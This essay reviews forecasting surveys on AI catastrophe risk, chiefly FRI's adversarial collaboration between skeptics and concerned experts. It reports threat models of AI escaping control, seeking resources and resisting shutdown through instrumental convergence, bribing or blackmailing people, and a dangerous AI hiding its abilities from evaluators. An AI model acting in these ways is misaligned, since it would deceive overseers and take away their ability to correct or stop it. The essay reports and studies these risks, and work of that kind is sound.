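"By 2070" is not very early by the standards of 2026. In 2025 METR and FRI ran a pilot survey about a much nearer scenario, where AI takes over much of AI research and progress speeds up at least threefold before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If new algorithms let developers reach the same performance with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. A threefold speed-up meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

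The eight experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the ten superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, most of the difference disappeared, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. Better scores on day-long research tasks would have been much less informative, since many of the forecasters already expected AI to pass that test by 2027.

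The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what would happen next. FRI and METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar factors, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, but expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events either way.

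This is close to a direct test of the idea that timelines explain the gap, and the results count against it. However, the survey had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also chose the experts for their technical AI research or their experience forecasting AI progress, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

The ninth wave of LEAP, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used a larger panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The middle column comes from the institute's *Automating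 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Catastrophe from AI by | Slow progress to 2030 | No assumption | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

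Forecasters with high and low estimates agreed that the risk increases partly because fast progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. Early AGI can therefore be more dangerous in each year after it arrives, as well as adding years in which harm could occur. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity.

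Timing explains only part of the fivefold difference. Someone told to imagine AI surpassing the best humans by 2030 will probably expect far more powerful AI in 2060 than someone told to imagine a capable assistant. As in McCluskey's guess, the date of AGI and its eventual power are hard to separate.

### Have superforecasters become more worried?

Superforecasters have shortened their timelines since 2022. In LEAP's eighth wave, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, their answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and 80% by 2100. If their chance of AGI by 2070 lies between those figures, the conditional risks from 2022 give an extinction estimate between 0.47% and 0.82%. That is two to almost four times their old estimate of 0.225%, but still below 1%. The calculation mixes two definitions of AGI, and LEAP's is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work.

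It is unclear whether their estimates rose that much. FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster medians for an AI catastrophe, but it does for a far smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the median expert at 62%. Superforecasters are evidently willing to predict serious harm from AI, but a 70% chance of an event this small is compatible with almost any estimate of extinction risk.

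Comparisons between 2022 and 2026 can mislead even where both figures exist. AI experts in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's experts put it at 5%. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, so the same people probably would not have become that much less worried. The difference more likely comes from the change of panel, since many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism and a long-standing interest in existential risk. A change in the superforecasters' median could have a similar cause unless FRI asked the same people the same question again.

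FRI has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models, one of which matched superforecasters' accuracy on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. On 10 September, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the figures from LEAP's experts. The models also gave a higher risk when they assumed faster progress. Each model forecast the highest score any AI would have on a combined capabilities index six months later, then estimated the risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of that forecast. This assumption raised the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47%.

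## What did skeptics and concerned experts find when they studied their disagreement together?

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to work out why. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two sides agreed on the chance of very capable AI this century, but that after eight weeks their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than 100. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

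### The participants and their task

FRI chose eleven "skeptics" from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

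Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The skeptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

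That is far more contact than many people had in the tournament, and it seems to have helped the two groups understand each other. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' list left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, but the skeptics may have missed an argument that mattered a great deal to the concerned group.

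### Few people changed their minds

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, a reason that had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth participant shifted some probability to futures in which AI takes control but people survive, and a fifth had found evidence that early humans drove fewer related species to extinction than the participant had assumed. The sixth gave no reason.

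Five skeptics raised their estimates of AI risk, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period when AIs would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior. Another, who had started at one in 100 million, guessed a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upward. This participant multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

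It is not unusual for beliefs to change this little in an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news to go on.

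How FRI chose participants also made persuasion less likely. The skeptics had already heard months of debate in the tournament and still thought the risk was tiny, while many of the concerned group worked on AI safety. Their failure to agree is therefore weak evidence of how the same arguments would affect someone without a settled view. The size of the gap between the groups isn't representative either, since the median AI expert in the tournament had put the chance of extinction at only 3%.

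### Powerful AI by 2100, human control until 2450

FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

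The skeptics could hold both views because an AI can do most mental work better than people and still be far from able to rule them. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the movement and handling of objects that people do without thinking. An AI that can't do much in the physical world would struggle to take control of physical resources.

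The skeptics also thought the world would be slow to adopt AI. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision to hold it back. The concerned group's median was 4%.

Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, or act through computer systems. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that far more capable systems would soon follow. Still, one of them said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was that fitting AI into the economy would take time.

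The groups could have made nearly identical forecasts for 2100 even if one expected powerful AI in 2035 and the other in 2090. The median forecast of the chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

But the participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten said it would raise their risk estimates, eight said it would lower them, and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, a concerned participant (all names are aliases), thought that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy humanity. Stella, also in the concerned group, pointed out that FRI's question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella therefore took growth on that scale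 to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems, which would lower Stella's risk estimate to 1%.

### Why the risk might be low even if AGI comes

Several of the skeptics' arguments would apply no matter when AGI arrived. Three skeptics said their biggest disagreement with the concerned group was about how many things would have to go wrong. An AI would have to become vastly more capable than people, acquire goals that threatened them, escape control and overcome all resistance. If each of these four steps has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.16%.

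The concerned group reversed this argument. For humanity to survive, they said, researchers have to learn how to give AI safe goals, developers have to use those methods, and nobody else can build a dangerous system. If each has a 90% chance, all three happen 73% of the time, which leaves a 27% risk. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". The arithmetic is sound in both, and the answer depends mostly on whether a forecaster expects survival or disaster if nobody does anything special.

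Skeptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and doubted that an AI would bother. Blake, a skeptic, compared killing everyone to hunting down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI might kill people without wanting to, by using up the resources they live on. They added that it might also see people as a threat, since humans who had built one powerful AI could build a rival.

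A related objection is that FRI's definition of existential catastrophe excludes an AI takeover that leaves survivors. To see how much survivors mattered, FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group. The skeptics' figure was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last few people explains part of the gap between the groups, but a 32-fold difference remained. The question doesn't fully address the objection, because an AI could take control while leaving most people alive.

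The groups also disagreed about what goals a capable AI would have. Skeptics thought that only a few of the many possible goals would require human extinction, and that training on human data would probably teach an AI human values. The concerned group relied on "instrumental convergence", the idea that resources and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. An AI might therefore seek both, whatever its developers had asked for. Skeptics accepted that this could happen but wanted evidence that it was likely. Some argued that an intelligent system would often have easier ways to achieve its goals than deception or violence.

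Skeptics had more faith than concerned participants in society's response to AI. They expected AI to cause visible harm long before it could kill everyone, and they expected people to react with regulation and better safeguards. Concerned participants doubted this because companies and governments gain by moving first, and some considered the leading laboratories already reckless. Still, three of the six concerned participants who became less worried gave society's response as their reason.

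These arguments reflected a deeper disagreement about evidence. Skeptics distrusted long chains of theory about events that had never happened, and pointed to failed warnings about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group replied that nothing in history closely resembles AI smarter than humans. When they did look for precedents, they cited the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

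Readers continued the dispute in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One suggested that the concerned side relies on theory because it is predicting a break with the past, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another replied that complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade a group with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. But those records come from short-run questions, and the skeptics' long-range forecasts are as untested as the concerned side's theories.

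### What evidence would change their minds?

FRI wanted to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. A good crux could change those estimates a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. For example, a terrifying disaster makes a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Each participant spent ten minutes per question on most of them and about an hour per question on four.

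The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the forecasts of Blake and Yael, the pair for whom its size was the median.

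| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative finding would narrow it by reassuring Yael. Averaging their forecasts on a scale of odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the negative one gets more weight. The expected gap, weighted by these chances, is about 21.7 points. FRI published a figure of 21.48, a reduction of about 5%, apparently because it measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either method, the best question they could find would leave nearly all of their disagreement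 unresolved.

A positive finding would affect the median skeptic much more than Blake, raising the skeptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%. But the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% from the median concerned participant. One concerned participant, Ume, would instead lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI would hide such abilities and only a safe one would demonstrate them.

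The question is still open in late 2026. Since 2023, AI agents have become much better at long software tasks and at hacking, skills an AI would need to copy itself and gather resources. The median skeptic's estimate of 1% now looks too low. But a positive answer requires evaluators to establish that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown in realistic conditions, and evading shutdown may be the hardest. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong argued that one version of the shutdown condition would take a team of human engineers to meet, because leading models run on specialized hardware.

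Other cruxes mattered to only one side. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own risk estimates, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't move. For skeptics, the most informative question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030. Participants may have assumed that only strong new evidence could change the minds of people whose reasoning they respected, and probably didn't mean that they would simply follow their peers.

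With eleven people in each group, much of the ranking is unreliable. When FRI repeatedly resampled the participants to see how much depended on chance, the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. FRI asked twice what the risk would be if two AI disasters occurred, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, below the 25% they gave without assuming any disaster.

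### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a world in which AI had made life so bad that people in the median country rated it below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that at least one of them would happen.

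| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. The two groups gave similar estimates for the whole period, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected most of it later. James, one of the skeptics, said that their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

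The groups agree partly because the category is broad. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to only about 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% came from other harms. The largest was a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. The concerned group's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%. FRI didn't ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so the skeptics' 30% could reflect extinction coming later, or mostly futures in which people survive but live badly.
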